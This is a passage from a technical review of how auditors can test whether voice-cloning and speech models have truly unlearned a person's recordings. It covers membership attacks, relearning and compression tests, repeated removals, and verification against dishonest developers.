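Cai and colleagues fine-tuned CosyVoice2 this way with $\varepsilon$ at 4 and at 10. The AUC of their speaker attack fell to 0.533 and 0.543, and that of their attack on single recordings to 0.518 and 0.534, all close to guessing. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With $\varepsilon=4$, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate could still flag up to about 55% of members, because $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 55. DP-SGD also usually protects individual recordings, not a person's whole set. If it did so here, the $\varepsilon$ for a person with 200 recordings would be up to 200 times larger, and the guarantee would put almost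 no limit on an attack's success.

The low scores may partly mean that the model learned little from the fine-tuning data. The researchers also warn that the method usually reduces speech quality. The method can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

### Probing inside a speech recogniser

An auditor who can see a model's internal activity can check it for traces of the person's recordings. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* does this with a speech recogniser built on HuBERT, a model that learns general features of speech from unlabelled audio. The researchers fine-tuned the recogniser on 100 VCTK speakers and chose five of them for it to forget. They also trained a second recogniser without those five, which makes the study unusually informative.

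Their unlearning method disperses each forget speaker's recordings inside the model. The researchers attach a small speaker classifier to the sixth of HuBERT's layers and train it to tell speakers apart. They then find the centre $c_s$ of the cluster that each forget speaker's embeddings form. During unlearning, the loss penalises any embedding $z$ that still points towards its centre:

$$L_{forget}=\ln\!\Big(1+e^{(\cos(z,\,c_s)-m)/\tau}\Big)$$

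The margin $m$ is 0, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the penalty falls as the embedding turns away. The developer also trains the recogniser to transcribe speech, using only the retained speakers' recordings. The aim is a model that still transcribes the forgotten people, as it would any stranger, but no longer groups their recordings together.

To check the result, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the recogniser's internal activity to judge whether a recording belongs with the training data. They tested it on recordings of the five speakers that were in neither recogniser's training data. In the early layers, its accuracy was above 0.8 for both the original model and the retrained one, which had not been trained on those speakers at all. Early layers represent raw sound, and people sound different whether or not a model has trained on them. An auditor who probed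 only the unlearned model could therefore wrongly report a leak.

At the sixth layer, the probe's accuracy was 0.75 for the original model and 0.52 for the retrained one. Both models received the same recordings, so differences between voices can't explain the gap. Training on the five speakers probably does. This is why a probe result needs a retrained control.

The table gives the main results. A higher membership score means the probe treats the recordings more like training data, though the paper doesn't define the score exactly.

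| Model | Forget WER | Retained WER | Forget membership score | Retained membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.90% | 7.75% | 60.1 | 70.4 |
| Retrained without the five | 11.05% | 7.43% | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Dispersion | 9.55% | 7.60% | 52.6 | 74.8 |
| Random labels | 7.60% | 6.91% | 47.6 | 75.1 |
| Gradient reversal | 99.61% | 6.91% | 64.4 | 78.0 |
| SCRUB | 99.56% | 6.79% | 43.0 | 77.6 |

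Dispersion matches retraining almost exactly on the forget speakers' membership score, at 52.6 against 52.7. The word error rates on those speakers are less reassuring. The rate was 8.90% for the original model, 9.55% for the unlearned model and 11.05% for the retrained model, so unlearning closed less than a third of the gap. The unlearned model may still benefit from having trained on those people. Miao and colleagues' auditor relies on transcription mistakes, so it might find a trace that the probe missed.

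The researchers also probed the same layer that Dispersion acts on, the sixth. They had chosen that layer because their probe had found the trace there. A simple classifier may miss a trace that a more flexible one would find. An auditor should probe every layer with a classifier that the developer did not use while designing the method.

### Benchmarks without a retrained control

Two benchmarks from 2025 test the removal of speakers from other recognition models. *Alexa, can you forget me?* (Koudounas, Savelli and colleagues, 2025) covers spoken-language understanding, in which a model identifies what a speaker wants. It tests eight methods of removing specific speakers' data from models, using four datasets in four languages. The methods differed greatly in effectiveness and in the amount of computation they needed.

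Cheng and Amiri removed whole speakers from speaker-identification models. The original models correctly identified the speakers to be forgotten 85.6% of the time and the retained speakers 87.3% of the time. These figures fell to 40.9% and 52.7% after random labelling, which trains the model on wrong names for the forgotten speakers, and to 14.5% and 17.1% after gradient reversal. Before unlearning, a membership attack classed 21.1% of the forgotten speakers' recordings as outside the training data. After unlearning, it classed about half of them that way, whichever method the researchers used.

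Fifty percent may be the wrong target, although a developer might present that result as success because it looks like random guessing. The tables include no retrained model for comparison. The attack uses the model's loss, and a model that never trained on a speaker has not learned to predict that speaker's name. Its loss on those recordings would be very high, so the attack would probably class nearly all of them as outside the training data.

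*QR-Erase* (2026) follows Cheng and Amiri's setup with a newer method and measures how often the correct speaker is among the model's top five predictions. This shows whether the model can still identify the person, but not whether their recordings still influence it.

### When the attack is too weak

A bad unlearning method can pass a test that uses a weak attack. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily this happens with image and text models. Most earlier studies used a population attack, which applies one rule to every training example. Hayes and colleagues built a per-example attack, which works out a separate rule for each.

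Vo
ices need a separate threshold for each person because scores vary more between people than they do with training. In Cai and colleagues' study, speakers in the training data scored only about 0.04 higher on average than speakers outside it. Suppose a model's clone of one person scores 0.70 without training on their recordings and 0.74 with it, while another person's clone scores 0.80 and 0.84. A single threshold of 0.77 would always place the first person outside the training data and the second inside it, whether or not the model had been trained on them. Separate thresholds of 0.72 and 0.82 would classify both correctly.

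To set a rule for one person, the auditor trains many models that never had the person's recordings and many others that trained on them and then unlearned them. The person's scores in each group form a bell curve, with means $\mu_r$ (retrained) and $\mu_u$ (unlearned) and spreads $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_u$. If the audited model gives the score $o$, the probability that it trained on the person and then unlearned them is

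$$p=\frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+\mathcal N(o;\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)}$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the height of each curve at $o$, and both histories are equally likely beforehand. For example, if the retrained models average 0.690, the unlearned ones average 0.706 and both spreads are 0.008, a score of 0.710 gives a probability of about 95%. Few auditors would notice a difference of 0.02 without the two groups for comparison.

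Hayes and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers, using 128 models of each kind for every image. Before unlearning, both attacks were more than 78% accurate. After the two best unlearning methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to guessing, while the per-example attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population attack's. On a language model, the per-example attack's accuracy stayed above 80% for everything except random strings of characters. The population attack ranked the methods in about the right order, so an attack that takes less compute may be enough to choose between methods, but not to certify one.

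None of the speech studies above uses a separate rule for each person. Setting such rules requires retraining, which is out of the question for a model that costs millions to train but may be affordable for a fine-tuned one. Hayes and colleagues set the rules for their language model using only ten retrained and ten unlearned copies, all fine-tuned from the same base. A developer could do the same for a cloning model, leaving one person's recordings out of half the runs. The auditor should also check that the scores form bell curves, because some unlearning methods split them into two peaks, which weakens this attack for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

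A single retrained model is an unreliable control. Hayes and colleagues trained a model on one image and then made it unlearn that image, repeating this 100 times and changing only the order of the training data. Their attack gave the wrong answer for ten of the resulting models. An audit of one model could therefore give a different result if the same unlearning method were run again.

### When forgetting leaves a mark

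Some methods change how the model treats a person so much that the change reveals their removal. After gradient reversal, the speech recogniser in the table got 99.61% of the forget speakers' words wrong but only about 7% of everyone else's. Anyone with a recording of one of the five forget speakers could submit it, receive nonsense and guess that the person had asked to be removed. The retrained model got 11.05% of the forget speakers' words wrong, which would not attract attention. SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions for forgotten data away from the original's, failed in the same way, but it had the lowest forget membership score in the table (43.0), so an auditor who treated lower as better would rank it first.

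The target is therefore the retrained model's score, and a score well below it is also a failure. TGU would fail too, because its recitations would be in a stranger's voice and the similarity would be far lower than for a person the model had never trained on. An auditor looking only for unusually close copies would conclude that the recordings had left no trace, even though the developer had trained on them again during unlearning.

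Over-forgetting can also develop during the procedure. Hayes and colleagues removed random strings from a language model and found them hardest to detect after two passes. By the tenth pass, the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning, because the model assigned those strings abnormally low probabilities. Different examples became hardest to detect at different times. If a developer removes ten speakers together and stops when their average result looks right, some speakers may still be detectable from the training and others from the unlearning.

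Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who did not ask to be removed. In Hayes and colleagues' tests, one method made nearly 70% of the retained images easier to identify as training data. The speech recogniser shows the same pattern, with a membership score for retained recordings of 69.8 after retraining but 74.8 after dispersion, probably because dispersion trains on those recordings again. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for leaks that unlearning causes in text models. There is no equivalent for speech, so an auditor should also run the membership test on some retained speakers.

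### How much a pass or a fail should count

Published detection rates show how unequal the two results can be as evidence. The table gives the factor by which each result would change the odds that the person was in the training data.

| Speaker-level test | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Effect of a flag on the odds | Effect of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, CosyVoice2, seven to nine recordings | about 95% | 1% | multiplied by 95 | divided by 20 |
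| Chen and colleagues, ten recordings | 10.2% | 0.1% | multiplied by 102 | divided by 1.1 |
| Teixeira and colleagues, loss with random noise | 13.4% | 1% | multiplied by 13 | divided by 1.1 |

A pass on either of the last two tests is almost worthless as evidence about one person, but a fail is strong evidence. Only Cai and colleagues' test is sensitive enough for a pass to mean much, and these rates come from models that had not gone through unlearning. A trace that unlearning has weakened but not removed would be harder to detect, so a pass would mean less.

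A pass counts only if the same test can detect the person in the original model. The test will probably miss someone whose recordings are a tiny share of a huge training set, and a pass after unlearning is then no evidence that the unlearning worked. If the test can detect the person, and the unlearned model's score falls within the range of several retrained models, the auditor can say that this attack found no remaining influence with these recordings. A different query might still find some. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, made a language model unlearn invented facts in English. The model then passed the standard test in English, Spanish and Italian but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. For a multilingual cloning model, the auditor should test with recordings in every language the person speaks.

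A score outside the retrained models' range shows that the unlearned model is not equivalent to one that never trained on the person, as long as those models match it in everything else. An unusually close copy of the voice suggests that the person's recordings still influence the model. The score can also fall outside the range because the copy is unusually poor, which suggests that the unlearning itself detectably changed the model.

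The developer may also have made an honest mistake, removing every file on its list but missing a podcast or mislabelled clip of the same person elsewhere in the training data. If the retrained models also learned from that recording, the comparison won't reveal it. Before accepting either result, the auditor should ask the developer to search the remaining data with a speaker verifier.

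## Testing whether the voice can come back

Cloning and membership tests examine a model as it is on the day of the audit. The developer may later fine-tune it, compress it to run on phones or alter it to remove another person's voice. Even a fairly small change to the weights can restore a voice that the model had stopped producing.

### What the outputs can't show

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) gives a simple example from image classification. A classifier's earlier layers turn a picture into a set of features, and its last layer uses those features to assign a category. The researchers retrained only the last layer, leaving out the pictures to be forgotten. Accuracy fell to 0% on the forgotten categories and was 93.2% on the others. A model retrained from scratch scored 0% and 94.7%. An auditor could hardly tell the two models apart from these scores, yet the first model's earlier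 layers were unchanged and still held whatever they had learned from the forgotten pictures.

Suppression in a cloning model may be just as shallow. TGU changes how Voicebox responds to certain prompts, but if the model can still clone the person, undoing that change brings the voice back. To test for this, an auditor has to change the model and measure whether the voice returns.

### Training the model on the voices again

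Among the studies of speaker suppression, only Kim and colleagues' first paper reports an attempt to bring the voices back. They trained the TGU model further on the ten speakers it had been trained to forget, once with 15 minutes of speech from each and once with about one minute.

| Model | Extra training steps | Forget SIM | Retained SIM | Forget WER | Retained WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
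| TGU | – | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| TGU, then 15 minutes per speaker | 36,250 | 0.735 | 0.303 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| TGU, then 1 minute per speaker | 14,500 | 0.162 | 0.226 | 2.8% | 4.6% |

With 15 minutes per speaker, the model cloned the ten people slightly better than the original had, but it lost most of its ability to clone anyone else. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model learned the voices anew rather than recovering them. In their view, the attacker has built a text-to-speech model for those ten speakers, and could have done so with any other model and enough recordings. They also conclude from the one-minute run that someone with only a short sample could not get the voice back.

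They are right that the original model did not return. But an attacker who wants one person's voice doesn't need the original model, and the fall in retained SIM doesn't show where the ten voices came from. The score of 0.735 suggests some new learning, because undoing the suppression alone should not produce better clones than the original model did. The rest of the rise from 0.169 could come from new learning, from an ability that TGU had left in place, or both.

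The one-minute result is even harder to interpret, because by the end of that run the model could barely clone anyone. The low forget SIM may show only that the training had ruined the model. This is likely, given how often the training repeated the same audio. If each step used 75 seconds of audio, as in the unlearning itself, the model went through the ten one-minute samples about 1,800 times, compared with about 300 times for the longer ones. Kim and colleagues report a single stopping point for each run, so readers can't tell whether the voices came back earlier and then disappeared as the model deteriorated.

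### A control for the recovery experiment

The auditor needs to run the same fine-tuning on a model that was never trained on the voice, to separate recovery from new learning. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) shows how misleading a recovery score can be without this control. The researchers made classifiers of handwritten digits forget the digit 3, then refitted the last layer on all ten digits. The refitted classifiers recognised 97.7% and 96.8% of the 3s after two common unlearning methods, but classifiers whose original training had included no 3s also reached 94% to 96% after the same refit. Only the excess over that range, less than two percentage points, is evidence that unlearning left something behind.

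Another test in the same paper separated the unlearned classifiers from the retrained ones much better. It used a simple linear map to translate each classifier's internal features into those of the original model. Accuracy on the 3s was then 84% and 93% for the unlearned classifiers, but only 47% to 71% for the retrained ones. An auditor with the original cloning model could try something similar with speaker features, though none of the speaker-suppression studies has done so.

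Choosing a control is harder for a cloning model. A fair control has to start from the same low score as the unlearned model, but the Voicebox that Kim and colleagues retrained without the ten speakers still clones them well, so it has almost nothing to relearn. The auditor could get a fair control by applying TGU to the retrained model too. Both models would then suppress the ten voices and differ only in whether their original training had included those speakers.

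This control can test a claim of influence removal. But both models may have the same cloning ability behind the suppression, so the control can't test Kim and colleagues' argument that any other model would have served the attacker equally well. Testing that argument requires a control that lacks this ability, ideally the same network trained on other people's speech without voice prompts.

The auditor then fine-tunes each pair of models on the same recordings and measures SIM on new clips at regular intervals. If $T(s)$ is the number of training steps a model needs to reach a similarity of $s$, the unlearned model's head start is

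$$H(s)=\frac{T_{\text{control}}(s)}{T_{\text{unlearned}}(s)}$$

A reasonable choice for $s$ is 0.46, which Kim, Kang and colleagues found to be the low end of the normal range for two genuine recordings of the same person. If the unlearned model reaches $s$ in 500 steps and the control takes 2,000, the head start is 4. Fine-tuning is partly random, so the auditor should repeat it several times on each model and disregard any head start no larger than the differences between control runs. The auditor should also plot retained SIM on the same graph, because it shows when a run has started to destroy the model.

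| Control | Unlearned model learns at the same speed | Unlearned model learns faster | Unlearned model learns more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the person, then suppressed with TGU | No sign that the original recordings still help | The recordings still influence the weights | Unlearning has left a different kind of mark |
| Same network without cloning ability | Supports Kim and colleagues' reading | Suppression left a useful ability in place | The model is less useful to an attacker than an ordinary one |

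Slow recovery is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures forgetting by how long relearning takes and trains models to lengthen that time. According to its analysis, the delay depends on how large the model's error is at the start and how unevenly the error responds to changing the model's weights in different directions. A developer could increase both without removing much of what the model has learned. An attacker might then still recover the voice by training for longer, or recover it quickly with a different training method.

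### Recovery without the forgotten material

An auditor can also rule out direct relearning by fine-tuning on some of the forgotten material and testing the model on the rest. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) did this with a language model that had unlearned a set of facts and scored 0% on them. After being fine-tuned on a tenth of those facts, the model answered more than 60% of the others correctly in the worst case. Kim and colleagues could not make this comparison because they fine-tuned on all ten forget speakers. If they had fine-tuned on five and tested the other five, any return of those other five voices would have had to come from something already in the model.

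Recovery may not require any forgotten material. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers that had unlearned particular pictures. Accuracy on those pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on the retained pictures alone, whereas a retrained model did not recover this way. Language models behave similarly. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, brought back harmful output by fine-tuning on public medical articles. *BLUR* (2025) tested three unlearning methods and found that even barely related text made the model's answers more like those it gave before unlearning.

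These experiments also need a control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets the standard that a retrained model should not regain the content after the same fine-tuning. But *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that fine-tuning on the retained part of TOFU, a common benchmark of facts about invented authors, can improve a model's answers about the forgotten part even if the model never saw that part. The two parts share patterns that the model can learn from either.

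The overlap is much greater in speech, where a model can learn to clone a stranger's voice from other people's recordings alone. If a forgotten voice returns after such training, that is evidence that suppression failed, but not that the person's recordings still influence the weights.

Newer methods resist relearning better. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a language model revealed 11% of the forgotten knowledge after relearning on retained data, compared with 18% for an earlier version of the same method. Nobody has published an equivalent test of a cloning model, in which the auditor fine-tunes it on other speakers and checks whether the forgotten voice returns. The closest evidence comes from cases where a developer removes a second person's voice.

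### When the next person asks

Kim, Kang and colleagues had Voicebox forget people one at a time. After each removal, the developer had to discard that person's recordings, so the next removal could use only speech from the person being removed and from retained speakers. They tested SGU, TGU and two additions to TGU from *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee et al., 2026). The first, update normalisation, penalises large changes to the weights. The second, selective fine-tuning, changes only the 30% of weights that matter most for forgetting. The last row of the table shows CORTIS, Kim, Kang and colleagues' own method.

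| Method | SIM of first speaker after requests 1, 2 and 3 | SIM of second speaker after requests 2 and 3 | Retained SIM after request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.649 |
| SGU | 0.165, 0.178, 0.233 | 0.075, 0.101 | 0.315 |
| TGU | 0.164, 0.612, 0.603 | 0.198, 0.546 | 0.582 |
| TGU with update normalisation | 0.229, 0.344, 0.638 | 0.140, 0.555 | 0.580 |
| TGU with selective fine-tuning | 0.154, 0.482, 0.553 | 0.077, 0.434 | 0.548 |
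| CORTIS | 0.162, 0.185, 0.172 | 0.122, 0.148 | 0.557 |

With TGU, removing the second speaker raised the first speaker's score from a stranger's level more than four fifths of the way back to its original level. Removing the third speaker then raised the second speaker's score again. SGU mostly avoided this, but by the third request the model had lost about half of its ability to clone any voice, so its low forget scores are weaker evidence that it forgot those speakers in particular.

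The researchers trace the problem to the part of the training that rewards the model for cloning retained speakers accurately. Once the first person's recordings are gone, nothing penalises the model for cloning that person too.

The second removal used no recordings of the first speaker, so the model can't have relearned that voice from them. TGU must have left most of the model's ability to clone it intact, which makes it less plausible that the model learned the voice entirely from scratch in the earlier 15-minute recovery run. This result doesn't show whether the first speaker's original recordings still matter.

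The five people in these tests also sounded quite different from one another, with similarities between −0.12 and 0.23, so an auditor can't retest only the earlier forget speakers who resemble the newest one.

### How CORTIS protects earlier removals

A developer could avoid the problem by running TGU again for everyone on the list at each new request, but would then have to keep the recordings of everyone who had asked for deletion. CORTIS, short for Cumulative Orthogonal Identity Suppression, is designed to protect earlier removals without those recordings.

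It first limits which weights a new removal may change. For every weight, the software estimates the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes to that weight affect the model's performance on a given task. It then computes

$$\text{saliency}_i=\frac{F_{f_i}+\epsilon}{\max\big(F_{R_i},\,F_{f_1},\,\dots,\,F_{f_{i-1}}\big)+\epsilon}$$

where $F_{f_i}$ is the weight's importance for forgetting the new speaker, $F_{R_i}$ its importance for retained speakers and $F_{f_1}$ to $F_{f_{i-1}}$ its importance for each earlier removal. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A weight scores high if it matters for the new removal and for nothing else. The software lets the top 30% change and freezes the rest.

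The reported overlap between the sets of weights chosen for different people ranged from 0.05 to 0.20, where 1 means identical. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.18, so for some pairs the selection separated the two people's removals no better than chance would.

The second part, orthogonal projection, limits the direction of change. During each removal the software records the main directions in which training pushes the weights. Later removals may not move the weights along them. If the columns of $U$ hold the protected directions and $\delta$ is a proposed change, the software applies

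$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-UU^{\top}\delta$$

If a model has two weights and the protected direction is $(1,0)$, a proposed change of $(3,4)$ becomes $(0,4)$. The model can still learn to suppress the new speaker, but only through changes that don't move the weights along the earlier directions.

Both parts seem to contribute. Without projection, the first two speakers' scores after the third request were 0.334 and 0.397, compared with 0.172 and 0.148 for the full method. The comparison with TGU is harder to interpret because the training settings differed. According to the paper's appendices, TGU trained for 10,000 steps at each request, while CORTIS used 1,000 much smaller steps for each request after the first. Gentler training alone would disturb earlier removals less, and the researchers don't report results for TGU with the same settings.

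After five requests, the five speakers scored 0.178, 0.096, 0.170, 0.114 and 0.033, all well below the researchers' limit of 0.32. Retained SIM had fallen from 0.649 to 0.527. TGU kept it at 0.631 after removing ten people together, so handling requests separately lowers retained SIM more, though five requests are too few to show how that loss grows. The method stores a fixed number of protected directions however many people ask. With hundreds of requests it would have to drop some of them, and earlier voices might start to return.

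Deleting the recordings doesn't remove everything derived from them. CORTIS keeps a Fisher map and a set of directions for each person whose voice it has removed. Nobody has tested whether these files could identify someone, but they record which parts of the model each removal relied on. A developer should therefore list them in any statement of what it still holds. Kim, Kang and colleagues tested only Voicebox and did not try to undo the suppression by fine-tuning, which they name as an open problem.

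### A defence that depends on the service

*ROVER* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated removals and deliberate relearning together in a model that generates images of faces, and compared its method with an earlier one called GUIDE. After two removals, the GUIDE model's images had an identity similarity of 0.12 to 0.14 to the forgotten faces. Fine-tuning on similar images raised this to between 0.89 and 0.92, while ROVER's score stayed at 0.04 to 0.10.

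ROVER achieves this by checking each incoming request. If the images look too similar to those of the person to be forgotten, the software treats the request as an attack and trains a decoy copy of the generator instead. The attacker sees the face return in the decoy, but the real generator stays frozen. The scores are unchanged because the software diverted the attack, so they aren't evidence that the weights would resist retraining. A company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted cloning model could use a similar defense, as long as it kept the weights private.

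The GUIDE result has the same gap as the TGU one, because Huang and colleagues did not run the fine-tuning on a generator that had never been trained on the faces. In their tests without any attack, which are easier to interpret, similarity rose between the early requests and the fifth, from 0.14 to 0.23 with GUIDE and from 0.05 to 0.15 with ROVER. Forgetting can therefore weaken gradually even with a method built to prevent interference. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (Park, Shin and Woo, 2026) studies the same kind of reversal in repeated unlearning outside speech.

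### Compression

A developer can undo unlearning without any further training. Developers often quantise a model, rounding its weights to fewer possible values, to make it smaller and faster. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that this can restore knowledge that a language model had unlearned. The researchers attribute this to unlearning usually changing the weights very little, to avoid harming the model's other abilities. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the quantised format allows only steps of 0.1. Both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears.

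Later results are mixed. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) made a language model forget facts about invented authors by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. After gradient reversal, accuracy on the forgotten facts was 0.028, but simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter raised it to 0.262. Accuracy on retained facts hardly changed, so the increase was not just a change in the model's overall performance.

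The effect did not appear when they merged the adapter into the main model before 4-bit compression. Their 8-bit results are also hard to believe. Every method scored exactly zero on the facts it was meant to forget, including some that had failed to unlearn them and scored about 0.6 at both full and 4-bit precision. Their proposed remedy survives compression, but it cuts accuracy on retained facts from 0.521 to about 0.045, which makes the model nearly useless. *KUDA* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The forgetting largely survived compression to both 8 and 4 bits, though 4-bit compression made the model somewhat worse in general.

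None of the speaker-suppression studies tests a compressed model. CORTIS might be especially vulnerable because rounding during compression could erase the small steps it takes after the first request. An auditor can easily check this by repeating the cloning test on every compressed version the developer distributes.

### How long a result lasts

A result applies only to the version of the model that the auditor tested. Each new removal, round of fine-tuning or compressed release can change the result, so the auditor has to test again after every update, even one unrelated to voices. The evidence from speech models covers only new removals. The evidence for fine-tuning and compression comes from text and image models. It justifies testing but doesn't show how often a voice would return.

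The retest has to include everyone the developer has removed so far. A few dozen outputs per person would catch a revival as large as TGU's but could miss an occasional clone, so the auditor should repeat the full cloning test before a major release.

Retesting a claim of influence removal takes more computation, because each new request changes the model needed for comparison. After five removals, the right comparison is a model retrained without all five people. *FIT to Forget* (2026), which studies repeated removals from language models, trains only a few comparison models and estimates the scores in between with a straight line. That may be accurate enough for an average, but one person's score might not follow the line.

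Every retest also needs recordings of people who asked the developer to delete theirs. Kim, Kang and colleagues' demonstration page has samples for each forgotten speaker after every request because the researchers kept test recordings. A company that had honoured the requests would have none, so the people themselves, or an independent auditor they trust, would have to keep some and supply them for each new test.

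## Reaching a verdict that others can check

Most people who depend on an audit can't repeat it. A voiceover artist has no access to the model's weights, and a regulator may not have the computers to retrain the model. They have to rely on an auditor, who relies on the developer to provide access and to describe honestly what it did. The auditor's report should therefore state what access the developer gave and how the auditor checked the developer's account.

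### What each level of access can support

An auditor may only be able to send prompts to a service, as a customer would. Some developers also share the weights, and a few may share the original model and the training records too.

| Claim | Queries only | Weights | Weights, original model and training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service doesn't clone the voice | Yes, for the conditions tested | Only with queries to the service as well | Only with queries to the service as well |
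| The model doesn't clone the voice without its filters | No | Yes, for the conditions tested | Yes, with the original model to show that the test works |
| The voice doesn't return after fine-tuning | Only if customers can fine-tune | Yes, for the methods tried | Yes, and the auditor can compare it with a control |
| The recordings no longer influence the weights | Can find evidence against it | Can find evidence against it | Can show that a given test finds no difference from retrained models |
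| The developer ran the procedure it describes | No | No | Partly, by repeating logged steps |
| The developer deleted the files | No | No | Partly, from inventories and deletion logs |

An auditor can run some trace tests, including Cai and colleagues' speaker test, using only queries to the model. For their test of whether a particular recording was used, the auditor also needs to know which public model the developer started from.

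More access helps with some questions more than others. In Teixeira and colleagues' tests, a speech recogniser's raw output scores helped far more in detecting particular recordings than in detecting speakers, and full access to the weights added almost nothing. An auditor who wants to know whether a company used someone's voice may therefore gain little from the weights, though testing recovery requires them.

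The last column also assumes that someone will pay to train the comparison models, which is realistic mainly for a voice added by fine-tuning.

### The same weights from different recordings

Even complete access to a speech model's weights may not show whether it was trained on a person's recordings. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the same weights can arise with or without a given piece of data. Each training step averages the effects of a batch of examples, and two different batches can have almost the same average effect. Some series of batches without the person's recordings may therefore produce the same model.

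They compare this to a castle built from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back and another has lent an identical spare, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle alone. Similarly, if "unlearned" means only that the weights could have come from training without the recordings, a developer could change nothing and claim the model already meets the definition.

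Using a small classifier of handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues reproduced individual training steps without a chosen example. The resulting weights differed by less than 0.0001, and by about 0.000001 with large batches. They conclude that unlearning can only be verified through the procedure used. The developer has to use one that removes the data's effect and provide evidence of having carried it out.

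Matching one step of a small classifier is much easier than matching the whole training run of a speech model. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) reports that earlier work found exact matches unrealistic in fixed-precision arithmetic, because tiny errors grow during training. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a randomly chosen example is extremely unlikely to be a good substitute unless someone has engineered the data. But a developer can search for substitutes, and approximate matches are harder to rule out than exact ones.

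The earlier definition of exact unlearning, which compares probability distributions, is also stricter than "could have come from", because a series of specially chosen batches may be possible but very unlikely. But an auditor with a single set of weights can't measure that probability, so the central argument still holds. Trace tests remain useful because they measure what someone can find out from the model now, although they can't prove how the developer made it.

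### When the developer wants to pass

A developer may want to avoid the cost of retraining or keep the benefit of the data. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest developer could falsely pass both main kinds of verification then available. One kind tests for the effects of data that users planted before training, and the other repeats the developer's recorded training steps.

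Their results are less alarming than that finding suggests. The only process that passed both checks took slightly longer than honest retraining. On one set of images, the resulting model scored 83.8 out of 100 on the data it was supposed to have forgotten, compared with 83.6 after honest retraining and 100 before any unlearning, so the developer would have gained almost nothing by cheating. A faster process kept the score at 100, but the planted-data check detected it. Passing both checks therefore doesn't prove honest unlearning, but using both makes cheating less worthwhile. These experiments covered only image classifiers.

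Checks that look only at a model's outputs are much easier to cheat. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, found that image and face recognisers could pass such checks about 97% of the time with their internal representations unchanged. Their proposed method compares the insides of the original and updated models. It measures whether the forgotten examples now activate different units, whether their representations have moved, whether their nearest neighbours have changed, and whether similar examples still lie close by. It then compares these changes with those for retained examples, and accepts that the model has forgotten only if at least two of the four are larger than chance would explain.

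The method gave the right answer 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the kind of request, and rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models. An auditor could adapt it to a cloning model to check that the developer had done more than add an output filter. But teacher-guided unlearning (TGU) probably also changes how the model represents the person's prompts, so an internal change wouldn't show that the original recordings no longer influenced it.

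### Planting recordings in advance

In a planted-data check, a person secretly marks some of their data before a company trains on it. The mark teaches the model an unusual response that only this person knows how to trigger. After asking the company to delete the data, the person tries the trigger again. If the response persists, the company probably still uses a model trained on the marked data.

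*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a statistical test. Suppose the trigger works 80% of the time on a model trained on the marked data and 10% of the time on any other. If the person tries it 30 times and accuses the company when it works at least ten times, they will wrongly accuse about one honest company in 2,000 and almost never miss a dishonest one. In the paper's experiments on images and text, 30 queries also kept both error rates below one in 1,000 when 5% of users took part and each marked half of their data.

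The check has to start before training, so it is too late for someone like Gayanne Potter, whose unmarked recordings the company already holds. The company must also not know who is sending the test queries, or it could treat them differently. Sommer and colleagues' method tests only one model, so it can't show whether the company deleted the files.

Speech researchers have developed similar marks to detect unauthorised training. *LambdaMark* (2026) describes a watermark (an identifying signal hidden in audio) that remains detectable in the output of a model fine-tuned on marked recordings. The researchers tested it on several audio generators, including the cloning model YourTTS. *CBW* (2025) uses planted triggers to reveal that a speaker verifier was trained on a protected dataset. Both can provide evidence that a company used the data, but neither has been tested as a check on unlearning.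 A suppression method could also remove the mark along with the voice while leaving the recordings' influence in the weights.

### Training logs and cryptographic proofs

A training log records the weights at regular points and the data used between them, so an auditor can repeat some of the steps and compare the results. If 5% of the entries were false, a random sample of 50 steps would have a 92% chance of including at least one false entry. But if the developer picked batches that imitate the missing recordings, every step would still reproduce correctly.

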